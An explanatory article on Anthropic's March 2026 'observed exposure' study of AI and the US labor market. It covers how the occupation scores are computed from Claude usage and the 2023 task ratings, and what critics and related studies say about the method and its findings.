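# Anthropic's March 2026 "observed exposure" study of AI and the US labor market

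## The study and the research it built on

*Labor market impacts of AI* examines how artificial intelligence is affecting employment in the United States. It was written by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, the company that develops and sells the AI model Claude. They set out to measure which occupations' work people already hand to AI, and to check whether workers in those occupations are losing jobs or struggling to get them. Anthropic published the results on March 5, 2026. Three days later, TechInformed reported, it corrected a chart of young workers' hiring that had the labels of its two groups swapped. Anthropic has a stake in the subject because it sells the product whose use the study measures. It is also the only holder of the records of that use, although the employment figures come from a government survey.

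Massenkoff and McCrory gave each occupation a score called observed exposure, or coverage. It is roughly the share of the occupation's tasks, weighted by time, that Claude is seen doing at work, with a discount where a person works through the task with Claude. Coverage is far below what language models could in theory handle. In computer and mathematical occupations it is 33%, compared with a theoretical 94%. Workers in the top quarter by observed exposure tend to be older, better paid and more educated than workers in occupations with no coverage, and more of them are women. The gap in unemployment between these two groups has not changed by more than chance could explain since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The evidence on hiring is less clear. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in the most exposed occupations fell by about 14% compared with 2022, which is barely statistically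 significant, and Massenkoff and McCrory found no such drop among workers over 25.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks rather than asking whether a machine can do the whole job. They work out which of those tasks a technology could affect and call the resulting share the occupation's exposure. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), trace the approach to work that David Autor and others published in 2003. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of schoolteaching, where AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. If a teacher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on grading, and AI can help only with that, the teacher's exposure is 10/40, or 25%.

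A school whose teachers grade twice as fast might employ fewer teachers, or it might keep them all and give pupils more attention, so a score of 25% does not mean that a quarter of teachers will lose their jobs. Autor argued in 2015 that technologies that take over some tasks often make people more valuable at the remaining ones, which raises demand for their labor. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added in 2018 that automation can also create new tasks.

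In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), whose ratings Massenkoff and McCrory use, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues conceded that it is unclear how far an occupation can be broken down into separate tasks. Some skills are tacit and do not appear on task lists, and some tasks cannot start until others are finished. They wrote that their exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown misrepresents how people work. Observed exposure relies on the same breakdown, so it has the same problem.

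### Where the data come from

The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and the work they involve. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used held 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, most of them specific to one occupation. One task for gambling cage workers, for example, is "Cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons". Massenkoff and McCrory work with around 800 occupations. Handa and colleagues point out that O*NET is static, so it lacks new kinds of work that AI creates, and that many of its descriptions are general enough to fit several occupations.

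Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supplied the theoretical ratings. They asked whether a large language model (the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Their measure, β, gives a task 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model both scored the tasks. By this measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when employers would adopt the technology or distinguish tasks in which AI would help a worker from tasks in which it would replace one. The ratings also date from early 2023.

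Massenkoff and McCrory took their data on actual use from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of data releases that match anonymized Claude use to O*NET tasks. For the first release, Handa and colleagues had Claude assign each of a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to the closest task, through a system that shows researchers only aggregated results. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations. The researchers classed 43% of conversations as automated, meaning Claude carried out the task with little human involvement, and 57% as augmentative, meaning the person was learning, revising or checking something with Claude's help. The first release left out business customers. The 2026 study uses later releases, with data from August and November 2025, and includes API traffic, the requests that software (mostly at businesses) sends directly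 to Claude.

To measure unemployment, Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Unemployed respondents report their previous job, so researchers can assign them an exposure score. The survey also interviews the same people in successive months, so it records when they start new jobs. People who have never had a job have no previous occupation to report, a gap that particularly affects the data on young workers. Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because unemployed people, by definition, want work and have not found it. They argue that a fall in job advertisements for one role may only mean that employers are advertising a related role instead.

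### Comparing two groups over time

Unemployment rises and falls for many reasons, so a rise among exposed workers after ChatGPT's release would prove little by itself. The authors therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how the gap between two groups changes after an event. Some invented figures make it concrete. Say that before the event 3.0% of exposed workers and 5.0% of unexposed workers are unemployed, and that afterwards the rates are 3.6% and 5.4%. The exposed group's rate has gone up by 0.6 percentage points. But the unexposed group's rate has gone up by 0.4 points, and AI is presumably not the reason. The estimated effect is what remains:

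(3.6 − 3.0) − (5.4 − 5.0) = 0.2 percentage points.

The subtraction isolates the event's effect only if the two rates would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is not always the case. Massenkoff and McCrory show that during the COVID-19 pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the less exposed workers, many of whom have in-person jobs. The gap swung widely for reasons unrelated to AI. The subtraction also measures only the difference between the groups, so the result would be zero if AI raised both unemployment rates by the same amount.

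### The record of earlier forecasts

Massenkoff and McCrory begin their study by warning that economists have a poor record of predicting which jobs a large change will destroy. Their main example is offshoring, the movement of work to other countries. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder ranked 817 occupations by how easily employers could send the work abroad. He estimated that between 22% and 29% of US jobs were offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. Blinder (2009), the version published in the journal *World Economics*, gives the same range. Computer programmers and data entry keyers ranked highest. Both are also among the occupations with the highest observed exposure, because work that passes entirely through a computer is easy to send abroad or to a language model.

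A decade later, Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's ranking with employment changes in 414 occupations. He found no relationship between how offshorable a job was and how much its employment had grown. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), quoted a New York Times count of the 26 occupations in Blinder's highest category for which Ozimek had data. Fifteen had gained jobs and eleven had lost them, for a combined loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. Massenkoff and McCrory write that most of the vulnerable jobs "maintained healthy employment growth", which is slightly more positive than these figures for the most offshorable group.

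It would be unfair to call Blinder's number a failed forecast. He stated that he was not estimating how many jobs would actually go abroad, and he expected the total to be much smaller than the number that could. The mistake lay in reading a measure of vulnerability as a prediction of loss, and a reader of observed exposure can easily make it again. Ozimek's data also suggest that the technology did reach these jobs, only by a different route. The share of people working from home grew most in the occupations that Blinder had ranked as most offshorable, so employers seem to have used better communications to hire remote workers inside the United States. (Ozimek wrote the paper for Upwork, an online marketplace for remote freelancers, which had an interest in that conclusion.)

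Massenkoff and McCrory, citing an earlier working paper by Massenkoff, report that the government's occupational forecasts usually got the direction right but were little better than extending past trends in a straight line. In a well-known 2017 estimate, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put about 47% of US jobs at high risk of computerization. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared their risk scores with what happened between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in occupations with high risk scores and 6% in those with moderate scores, and both groups did worse than the low-risk group. The scores therefore had some predictive value, but they put the high- and moderate-risk groups in the wrong order. Average wages rose in all three groups. The test is rough because it covers only 70 occupations, chosen from the extremes of a separate AI ranking, and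 the period includes the pandemic.

Even in hindsight, economists disagree about how industrial robots affected employment. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared US local labor markets and found that robots lowered both employment and wages. Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries across 17 countries and found no significant fall in total employment.

The debate over trade with China is closer to the Anthropic study's method. According to MIT Sloan's *What is China shock?*, the United States lost 1 million manufacturing jobs and about 2.4 million jobs overall after imports from China surged from 2001, figures that politicians often repeat. A commentary from the Archbridge Institute objects that the underlying papers measured effects in particular local labor markets, not a national total. CSIS's *The China Shock* concludes that there is "little consensus" on the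 employment effects. The Archbridge objection applies to any comparison of more and less affected groups. Such a comparison can show that one group fared worse than another, but calculating a national total requires further assumptions about how the less affected group would have fared.

### A method fixed in advance

Massenkoff and McCrory published when they did because of this history. A shock as large and sudden as the pandemic is visible without refined statistics. They think AI may instead resemble the internet or trade with China, with effects that build slowly and mix with those of trade policy and the business cycle. Massenkoff told Axios that economists still debate how the China shock affected jobs (*Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector*, 2026). He and McCrory therefore want to settle on a measure and a test "before meaningful effects have emerged", then repeat the analysis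 as new data arrive. Axios described the project as an early-warning system.

It makes sense to choose a measure before layoffs begin, because a researcher who chooses one afterward can pick, even unintentionally, the one that shows the expected result. Anthropic has also released the scores for each task and occupation, so outsiders can run their own employment tests with them. But the method is not entirely fixed. The researchers plan to add new usage data, and they say that someone could also update the 2023 ratings. As the scores change, the occupations in the most exposed group may change too, and a later result could differ from the first partly because the groups contain different workers.

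### Four readings of the results

Massenkoff and McCrory interpret their results as showing no change in unemployment. If AI had already displaced exposed workers in large numbers, the unemployment gap between them and less exposed workers should have widened, but so far the researchers cannot distinguish the change from zero.

Using records from the payroll company ADP, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%, mainly because employers were hiring fewer of them. If they are right, the unemployment rate may be the wrong measure, because a graduate who cannot find a first job may go back to school or stop searching, and would then not count as unemployed.

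Another objection is that observed exposure describes Claude's customers, not the workforce. Handa and colleagues thought it "quite likely" that their sample differed from the data of other AI providers. Fortune (2026) presented the gap between use and capability as a finding about "actual AI adoption" in general, though it noted that the authors had measured adoption with Claude's data. If accountants, for example, mostly use another company's model, their occupation will score too low, and some may end up in the wrong group when the authors compare unemployment.

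Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expect large job losses that have not yet begun. A Carnegie Endowment paper describes an "alarmed" camp whose members fear that AI will perform some jobs' tasks from end to end, and that competition from companies built around AI will speed up layoffs. They can accept every figure in the study because their claim is about later years. Anthropic's economists have since built a model of how AI might affect US jobs, growth and unemployment. In *What will our economic future look like?* they invite readers to enter their own assumptions about AI's capabilities and see the resulting economy.

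## How observed exposure is calculated

Massenkoff and McCrory score each task, then average the scores, weighted by time, to get a score for each occupation. A task scores zero unless Eloundou and colleagues rated it as work that a language model could speed up and Claude's records include enough work-related use for it. Tasks that meet both conditions score between 0.5 and 1, and a task's score rises with the share of its use that is automated.

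The study describes these steps in words and gives the exact values in an appendix. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) restates the appendix as equations and uses Anthropic's task scores to calibrate a separate exposure index developed at MIT. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) gives the same threshold and weights in a comparison of seven exposure measures.

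### How a conversation becomes a count

The study uses two sets of usage data, from August and November 2025. According to Steele and Cruz, the August set holds 1,909,132 records from a single week, about half of them chats and half API requests.

Anthropic matches each record to an O*NET task with Clio, its privacy-protecting system (since renamed Anthropic Insights). Accounts of the matching differ. Handa and colleagues had Claude choose the closest task. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) say that Clio turns the conversation and every task description into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and picks the task whose list is nearest to the conversation's.

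On either account, the conversation is matched by its content, regardless of the user's occupation. If a marketing manager asks Claude to write a program that sorts customer records, the conversation will probably count toward a programming task and so help raise the score for computer programmers.

O*NET describes each occupation separately, so many of its tasks are nearly identical. Massenkoff and McCrory split the counts among tasks whose meanings are very close. For example, if 270 conversations concern customers' billing questions and three occupations list almost the same task, an even split gives each task 90 conversations. Without the split, one task might receive all 270 because of a small difference in wording. But if the split comes before the test for sufficient use, which requires at least 100 conversations, all three tasks would score zero, even though people used Claude for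 this kind of work 270 times.

The score counts API traffic and, among chats, only those related to work. Steele and Cruz point out that the public release of the August data does not separate work from other use. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce this step from that release alone and have to rely on the finished task scores. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) identifies the file containing these scores as task_penetration.csv in the Economic Index dataset. Anthropic uses "penetration" there to mean the coverage of a single task.

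### Five patterns of use

Claude also sorts the records by how the person and the model divide the work. There are five patterns, two of which Anthropic treats as automated:

- **Directive:** the user hands over a task and Claude completes it, as when someone asks for a product description and takes the result.
- **Feedback loop:** Claude does the work while the user supplies small corrections or results, for example by pasting in the error message that a program produced.

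The other three are augmentative:

- **Iteration:** the user and Claude refine an idea or a piece of work together.
- **Learning:** the user asks Claude to explain or teach something.
- **Validation:** Claude critiques or edits something that the user has already made.

Feedback loops and iteration both involve several exchanges about the same piece of work, but they differ in how much the user steers. A task that people carry out entirely through feedback loops scores twice as high as one they carry out entirely through iteration.

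The balance between automated and augmentative use also shifts from one release to the next. Anthropic reported that automated use had overtaken augmentative use on Claude.ai in its August data, and that augmentative use was ahead again by November. Steele and Cruz put the automated share of the August chats at about 40%. They counted conversations that fitted none of the five patterns as augmentative, which may explain their lower figure.

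Massenkoff and McCrory count all API traffic as automated, whatever the pattern, because businesses that use the API tend to have built Claude into their routine operations. By Steele and Cruz's count, only about 70% of API requests in August fell into the two automated patterns. There is a case for ignoring the pattern, since a company's software might send every outgoing letter to Claude for checking, and each request would look like validation even though no employee took part. A task with only API traffic, 70% of it in the automated patterns, scores 1 under this rule but would score 0.85 if it were classified by pattern. The rule likely affects computing and office occupations most, because Anthropic found that API customers use Claude for coding and administrative tasks more than people on Claude.ai do.

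### The formula

A task's coverage is 0 if its β is below 0.5 or if it has fewer than 100 work-related uses. Otherwise:

task coverage = 0.5 + 0.5 × (automated work chats + API requests) ÷ (all work chats + API requests)

The fraction is the automated share of use. If it is 0, the task scores 0.5, and if it is 1, the task scores 1. The occupation's score is then:

observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × task coverage)

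The theoretical score for an occupation uses the same time shares but averages β itself:

theoretical score = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × β)

β enters the two scores differently. In the theoretical score, a task that needs extra software counts half as much as one that a model can speed up on its own. In observed exposure, both kinds of task pass the test. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn that the half weights for extra software and for augmentative use are not interchangeable.

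Mouchel and colleagues describe the threshold of 100 uses as a safeguard for privacy and reliability, and note that it is about 0.0025% of traffic. That implies about 4 million records in all. Only 1,354 of the 17,998 tasks in the released file, or 7.5%, score above zero, because use is very uneven. In November 2025 the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Claude.ai and 32% of API traffic. If the records were spread evenly, each task would have about 220, well above the threshold.

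Steele and Cruz report that about 44% of tasks have a β below 0.5. That leaves around 10,000 tasks rated feasible, of which about 13% score above zero. Roughly half of all zeros therefore belong to tasks that a language model could in theory speed up but that appeared too rarely in Claude's records. Mouchel and colleagues caution that a zero of this sort may mean that people do the task without AI, that they use another company's product for it, or that the task is too rare to show up.

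Above the threshold, more use does not change a task's score. A task with 100 uses scores the same as one with 100,000 if the automated share is the same. Yin and Ogut describe the measure differently, as the Eloundou ratings weighted by each occupation's share of Claude conversations. Under that formula, heavier use would keep raising an occupation's score, which does not happen under the appendix formula. The composite that Yin and Ogut rebuilt for their own tests is therefore not quite the one that Massenkoff and McCrory used.

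A task's score does not measure how much of the task Claude completes, though Steele and Cruz interpret it as the fraction of a feasible task that Claude was handling in late 2025. A score of 0.5 means that people used Claude for the task at least 100 times and always in an augmentative way. The share of workers who used it could be one in a thousand or more than half. The score also does not reflect how well Claude did the work. Massenkoff and McCrory left out Claude's success rate, which Anthropic had used to weight coverage in a related measure published in January 2026.

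### Where the time shares come from

O*NET does not record how long workers spend on each task, so Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate it. McCrory had already used this method in a 2025 paper with Alex Tamkin, another Anthropic researcher. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues object that Tamkin and McCrory tested their estimates only by rewording the prompt and checking whether the answers agreed. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and nobody had compared them with an outside record of how people spend their day.

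Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculated their own time shares from how often workers do a task and how long it takes each time. They took the frequencies from O*NET's surveys. For the durations, they asked a language model which of two tasks takes longer, rather than how many minutes each takes, because they assumed that models can rank durations even if they cannot state them accurately. They then solved for durations that fit these rankings and add up to a normal working day.

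The choice of weights can matter a great deal for a single occupation. Massage therapists have several tasks that a language model could speed up, such as keeping treatment records and writing treatment plans. These make up 44% of the job when the weights depend only on whether O*NET lists a task as core or supplemental, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that they take up only 16% of working time.

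### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe a grants officer with a 40-hour week and four tasks.

| Task | Hours | Share of time | β | Work-related use of Claude | Task coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to applicants | 16 | 40% | 1 | 1,000 chats, all augmentative | 0.5 |
| Enter application data | 8 | 20% | 0.5 | 500 chats (200 automated) and 500 API requests | 0.85 |
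| Compare budgets with past awards | 10 | 25% | 0.5 | 40 chats | 0 |
| Visit funded projects | 6 | 15% | 0 | None | 0 |

The theoretical score is the time-weighted average of β:

(0.40 × 1) + (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.15 × 0) = 0.625, or 62.5%.

For observed exposure, the letters get the minimum score for a task that passes, 0.5. Data entry has 200 automated chats and 500 API requests among 1,000 uses, so its automated share is 0.7 and its coverage is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The budget comparison is feasible but falls short of 100 uses, and the site visits fail both tests. The result is:

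(0.40 × 0.5) + (0.20 × 0.85) + (0.25 × 0) + (0.15 × 0) = 0.37, or 37%.

Now suppose that grants officers stop writing the letters with Claude's help and simply have Claude produce them. The number of uses stays at 1,000, but all of them are now automated, so the task's coverage rises from 0.5 to 1:

(0.40 × 1) + (0.20 × 0.85) = 0.57, or 57%.

The occupation's score rises by 20 percentage points, half the share of working time spent on letters, although Claude is used for the same tasks as before. Massenkoff and McCrory intended this, because they expect automated use to be a better sign of effects on jobs. If the number of letter-writing chats had instead risen from 1,000 to a million with the original augmentative pattern, the score would have stayed at 37%.

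With 60 more chats, all augmentative, the budget comparison task would reach the threshold of 100 uses. Its coverage would jump from 0 to 0.5, adding 12.5 points to the original score. A small change in use can therefore change an occupation's score a lot if the task takes up much of the working week.

In the example, data entry contributes more to observed exposure (0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17) than to the theoretical score (0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10), because the theoretical score weights the task by its β of 0.5, while observed exposure uses β only to decide whether the task counts. If Claude fully automated all three feasible tasks, observed exposure would reach 85%, well above the theoretical 62.5%. Massenkoff and McCrory present the theoretical score as the area that observed exposure will grow to cover, but it is not a true ceiling. The mismatch hardly matters at present, since computer and mathematical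 occupations have a theoretical score of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%.

### The judgment calls

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge making "judgment calls" at every step, and they list four: how β should enter the calculation, how much use is enough, how to treat rare tasks, and how much more automated use should count than augmentative use. The data could not settle any of these questions. For instance, they chose the half weight for augmentative use without estimating how many fewer jobs such use puts at risk.

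The threshold is a fixed 100 uses, which is a problem for rare tasks. An occupation with 2,000 workers will generate far fewer conversations than one with 2 million, even if its workers use Claude just as often, so its specialized tasks may never reach the threshold. Some of those tasks closely resemble work for which people use Claude constantly, but splitting the counts helps only where the wording is similar enough for Massenkoff and McCrory to treat the tasks as near-duplicates.

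A fixed threshold also makes coverage depend on the sample size. Anthropic (2026) began sampling at a higher rate for its June 2026 Economic Index report. If the sample doubled and the threshold stayed at 100, a task would need only half its former share of traffic to pass, so coverage would rise even if nobody used Claude differently. Massenkoff and McCrory could avoid this in later rounds by holding the threshold at 0.0025% of traffic.

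The weights greatly affect how high the scores are. The grants officer's observed exposure is 37% when purely augmentative use counts for half. It would be 14% if that use counted for nothing and 60% if it counted in full. A figure such as the 33% for computer and mathematical occupations therefore depends partly on a weight that could reasonably have been set differently.

### Do the rankings survive other choices?

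Massenkoff and McCrory recalculated the scores under many alternative choices and compared the order in which the occupations came out. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and looks only at positions. It equals 1 if two lists have the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is:

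rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of occupations. If there are five occupations and a new weight makes the second and third swap places, each of those two moves by one rank. The sum of the squared rank changes is then 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the new weight instead halved every score, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be 1.

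Massenkoff and McCrory describe the correlation across the alternatives as "exceedingly high", but they give no figure in the main text and refer readers to the appendix. Steele and Cruz report that the scores were not sensitive to the time weights but were somewhat sensitive to how finely the calculation divides work into tasks.

Changing the weight on augmentative use can change how occupations rank. If Claude fully automated one task taking up 30% of the time in a second occupation, and did nothing else there, that occupation would score 30% at any weight. The grants officer would rank above it, at 37%, with the half weight, and below it, at 14%, if augmentative use counted for nothing. Massenkoff and McCrory's check indicates that such reversals are uncommon or small among real occupations.

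The unemployment test depends mainly on stable rankings, because it compares workers in the top quarter with workers in occupations that score zero. Whether a programmer's score is 75% or 50% doesn't matter to the test, as long as programmers stay in the top group. The zero group is less reliable, because a lower threshold would give some of its occupations a positive score and remove them from the comparison. An overall correlation could remain high even if this happened.

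A list of the most exposed jobs can also change even when the correlation is high. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied their time shares to theoretical ratings, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations changed, and analytical jobs replaced some of the clerical ones. This result and Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that time weights hardly matter could both be true even of the same data, though the two studies used different ratings and time estimates. For example, if 11 of 800 occupations fell by 20 places, another 11 rose by 20 to replace them, and the rest stayed put, the rank correlation would still be 0.9999.

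Mouchel and colleagues show that rank correlations give little information about levels of exposure. They compared five sets of exposure ratings (the original 2023 ratings and four versions of their own) with Anthropic's occupation scores. The rank correlations were almost identical, between 0.69 and 0.70, but the average task score ranged from 0.26 to 0.47. Any of the five sets could therefore be used to find which occupations are more exposed, but they give very different estimates of how exposed those occupations are.

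The check also doesn't test the source of the data, because every alternative that Massenkoff and McCrory tried used the same records of Claude use. If workers in an occupation mostly use other AI products, all the rankings would place that occupation too low and still agree closely with one another. Yin and Ogut argue that this platform selection is substantial. Testing for it requires data from other AI products or from surveys of workers.

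### The influence of the 2023 ratings

Observed exposure depends partly on what Eloundou and colleagues thought language models could do in early 2023. A task they gave a β of 0 has zero coverage, however much people use AI for it. When they rated what a model could do alone, they assumed it could take in only 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. For a β of 0.5, they allowed extra software, such as tools for retrieving information or processing images.

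So far the filter has removed little, because tasks with a β of 0 account for 3% of the Claude use in the first four Economic Index reports. It is also useful, since a conversation matched to a physical task may only be a request for advice about it. But the filter will become a bigger problem as models improve. If people begin to use Claude heavily for work that the 2023 raters thought infeasible, the measure will exclude that work until someone updates the ratings.

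The filter limits what researchers can learn by comparing the two measures. Mouchel and colleagues point out that observed exposure cannot identify tasks that the 2023 ratings wrongly ruled out, because the calculation sets those tasks to zero. For the same reason, Meng and Chen do not treat observed exposure as independent of the theoretical ratings. If a study finds the same employment pattern with both measures, the second result only partly confirms the first.

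Among the tasks that pass the filter, however, the ratings have little connection with actual use. Mouchel and colleagues tested how well β separates tasks with positive coverage from those without, using 1,863 tasks that pass the filter. If one task of each kind is picked at random, the probability that the used task has the higher β is 0.543, counting ties as a half, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This lends some support to the decision to treat a β of 0.5 and a β of 1 alike.

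## The gap between what AI could do and what Claude is seen doing

Massenkoff and McCrory plotted theoretical capability and observed exposure for 22 groups of occupations on a radar chart, which spread widely online. A blue area shows the share of job tasks that language models could theoretically perform, and a much smaller red area inside it shows observed exposure. Each group's scores are averages across its occupations, weighted by employment.

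Theoretical coverage is 94% in computer and mathematical occupations, while observed coverage is 33%. In office and administrative occupations, theoretical coverage is 90%. It is 94% for business and finance, 91% for management, 89% for legal occupations, 85% for architecture and engineering, and 84% for arts and media (Euronews, 2026). Observed coverage of legal occupations is barely above 20% (Romero, 2026, *Anthropic's New AI Report Accidentally Reveals an Industry-Sized Weak Spot*). Some work falls under neither measure, such as pruning trees, operating farm machinery and representing clients in court.

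Massenkoff and McCrory expect the red area to "grow to cover the blue" as models improve and more people adopt them. Romero thinks the chart supports the opposite reading just as well. A model that could speed up a task in principle may still not be good enough at it in a real workplace, in which case the gap shows the limits of AI rather than its room to grow. Choosing between these readings requires knowing why people don't use Claude for the uncovered tasks and whether the blue area accurately measures what AI could do.

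### Why a feasible task may go unused

Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that models are not yet good enough at some of these tasks. Other tasks may be slow to change because of legal constraints, a need for particular software, or a step that a human has to check. Their example is "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies", which has a β of 1. They agree that a language model could speed this up, but they have not seen Claude do it. A model could draft the message to the pharmacy in seconds, but someone with authority to prescribe still has to approve the refill.

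Some of these obstacles will last longer than others. A better model removes a limit on capability, and a company can build missing software, but a licensing law may stay in place for decades. The task's coverage is zero in every case, so readers can't tell from the chart which obstacle a task faces.

Survey evidence suggests that the models' limits are only part of the explanation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers. People used generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers did. Exposure scores explained some of the variation in adoption, "but far from all". If AI were simply unable to do the work, people in very similar jobs should mostly have made the same choice about using it. This counts against Romero's reading, although some non-users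 may have tried AI and found it not worth the trouble.

Cost can also keep a feasible task out of the usage data. Robots are an extreme case. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that they can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Price is probably a smaller obstacle for language models because they don't need an expensive body. Still, the theoretical ratings don't account for price.

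### What the 97% figure means

Massenkoff and McCrory nevertheless call theoretical capability and actual use "highly correlated". In the previous four Economic Index reports, 97% of Claude use went to tasks that the 2023 raters had considered feasible. Tasks that a model could speed up on its own made up 68% of use, and tasks that needed extra software made up 29%.

How high 97% is depends on how many tasks the raters considered feasible. Mouchel and colleagues report that the 2023 ratings put 13.5% of tasks in the category where a model is enough and 41.4% in the category that needs extra software or image processing. If people had spread their use of Claude evenly over all tasks, about 55% of it would have gone to feasible ones. The actual share is far higher, so the raters identified the kind of work people use a language model for.

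Most feasible tasks have too little use to count as covered, even though nearly all use falls on feasible tasks. The 97% figure also doesn't show that Claude halves the time these tasks take, because a person may use it and save only a few minutes. The figure is a share of use, so a few very common tasks can dominate it. This is how 68% of use can go to tasks with a β of 1 even though β hardly predicts which feasible tasks pass the threshold for coverage.

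### How the 2023 ratings were made

Eloundou and colleagues required a model to halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality, meaning that the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. They called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because raters could easily interpret it. They also guessed that savings in real workplaces would be lower than their estimates.

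A task counted as directly exposed if a person could reach the 50% saving with ChatGPT or the OpenAI Playground, a web page for trying the company's models. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 models when people did the labeling, though Eloundou and colleagues write that what they had seen of GPT-4 strongly influenced them. If the model alone was not enough, raters considered whether additional software that "could be developed on top of" it would produce the saving. The software did not have to exist, so raters had to imagine it and judge how well it would work.

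The human raters were the researchers and some contractors who had reviewed output from OpenAI's models. They knew the models well, but Eloundou and colleagues concede that they did not come from a wide range of occupations and may have misjudged unfamiliar jobs. They mostly rated O*NET's 2,087 general work activities instead of its individual tasks, usually without knowing which occupations an activity belonged to. One activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a gambling cage worker who cashes a check in person and an online merchant who emails a confirmation. An early version of GPT-4 also rated every task, paired with its occupation. Nobody timed workers doing the tasks with and without a model.

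The human and GPT-4 ratings gave the same β for 65.6% of tasks. When the researchers reworded GPT-4's instructions, 76% of its ratings stayed the same.

Most of this disagreement concerns how much a model can do alone. On that question humans and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time, which sounds high. But humans considered only 15% of tasks directly exposed, and GPT-4 only 14%, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time even if they had picked those tasks at random:

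(0.15 × 0.14) + (0.85 × 0.86) = 0.75.

They did much better on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without extra software, agreeing 82.1% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Observed exposure uses only this more reliable judgment.

### Are the theoretical figures made up?

The technology journalist Christopher Mims argued that the theoretical capabilities shown in the chart's blue area are totally made up, so the chart means basically nothing, according to 404 Media's *AI Job Loss Research Ignores How AI Is Utterly Destroying the Internet*. 404 Media is milder, describing the inputs of such studies as guesses "to some degree".

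The milder description is more accurate. The raters applied a written rule, humans and GPT-4 mostly agreed on which tasks were exposed, and people later used Claude mainly for those tasks. Mims has a stronger case about the size of the blue area. Most of the tasks the raters considered feasible required extra software, and a guess about software that someone might build is much weaker evidence than a test of an existing model.

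404 Media separately complains that matching AI use to job tasks misses the damage done by AI-generated spam and pornography. A journalist who loses readers to AI-written pages loses income even if nobody uses Claude for any task listed for journalists. That loss would not appear in either area of the chart.

### Why the original averages are so much lower

The chart's theoretical figures are above 80% for at least seven occupational groups, which is surprisingly high given the averages in the study they come from. Eloundou and colleagues found that a model alone could speed up about 14% of the tasks in an average occupation. Their β measure, which also counts tasks that need extra software at half weight, averaged 0.30 in the human ratings and 0.34 in GPT-4's. Counting those tasks in full raised the averages only to 46% and 55%.

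One reason is that these averages include cooks, roofers and other people who do mostly physical work, while the groups above 80% work mainly at desks. There seems to be another reason. Massenkoff and McCrory describe the blue area as an average of β, which would count a task at half if it needs extra software. A group could then reach 94% only if at least 88% of its working time went to tasks that a model can speed up alone, since the other 12% would add at most 6 percentage points. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters found that such tasks made up half or more of the work in only 2.3% of occupations.

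Mouchel and colleagues averaged β by group from the same 2023 ratings and got 0.52 for business and finance and 0.49 for legal occupations, compared with 94% and 89% on the chart. The most likely explanation is that the chart gives full weight to tasks that need extra software. Its caption supports this, since it describes the blue area as a share of tasks, not an average score.

If so, the two figures for business and finance can be combined to estimate how much of the work falls into each category. Let *a* be the share of work that a model could speed up alone and *b* the share that needs extra software:

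a + b = 0.94
a + 0.5b = 0.52

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.5b = 0.42, so *b* is 84% and *a* is 10%. The result is rough because the chart weights tasks by time and occupations by employment, while Mouchel and colleagues gave every occupation equal weight. Still, it suggests that in early 2023 a model alone could have halved the time for only about a tenth of this work, and that the rest of the blue area depended on software that someone might build.

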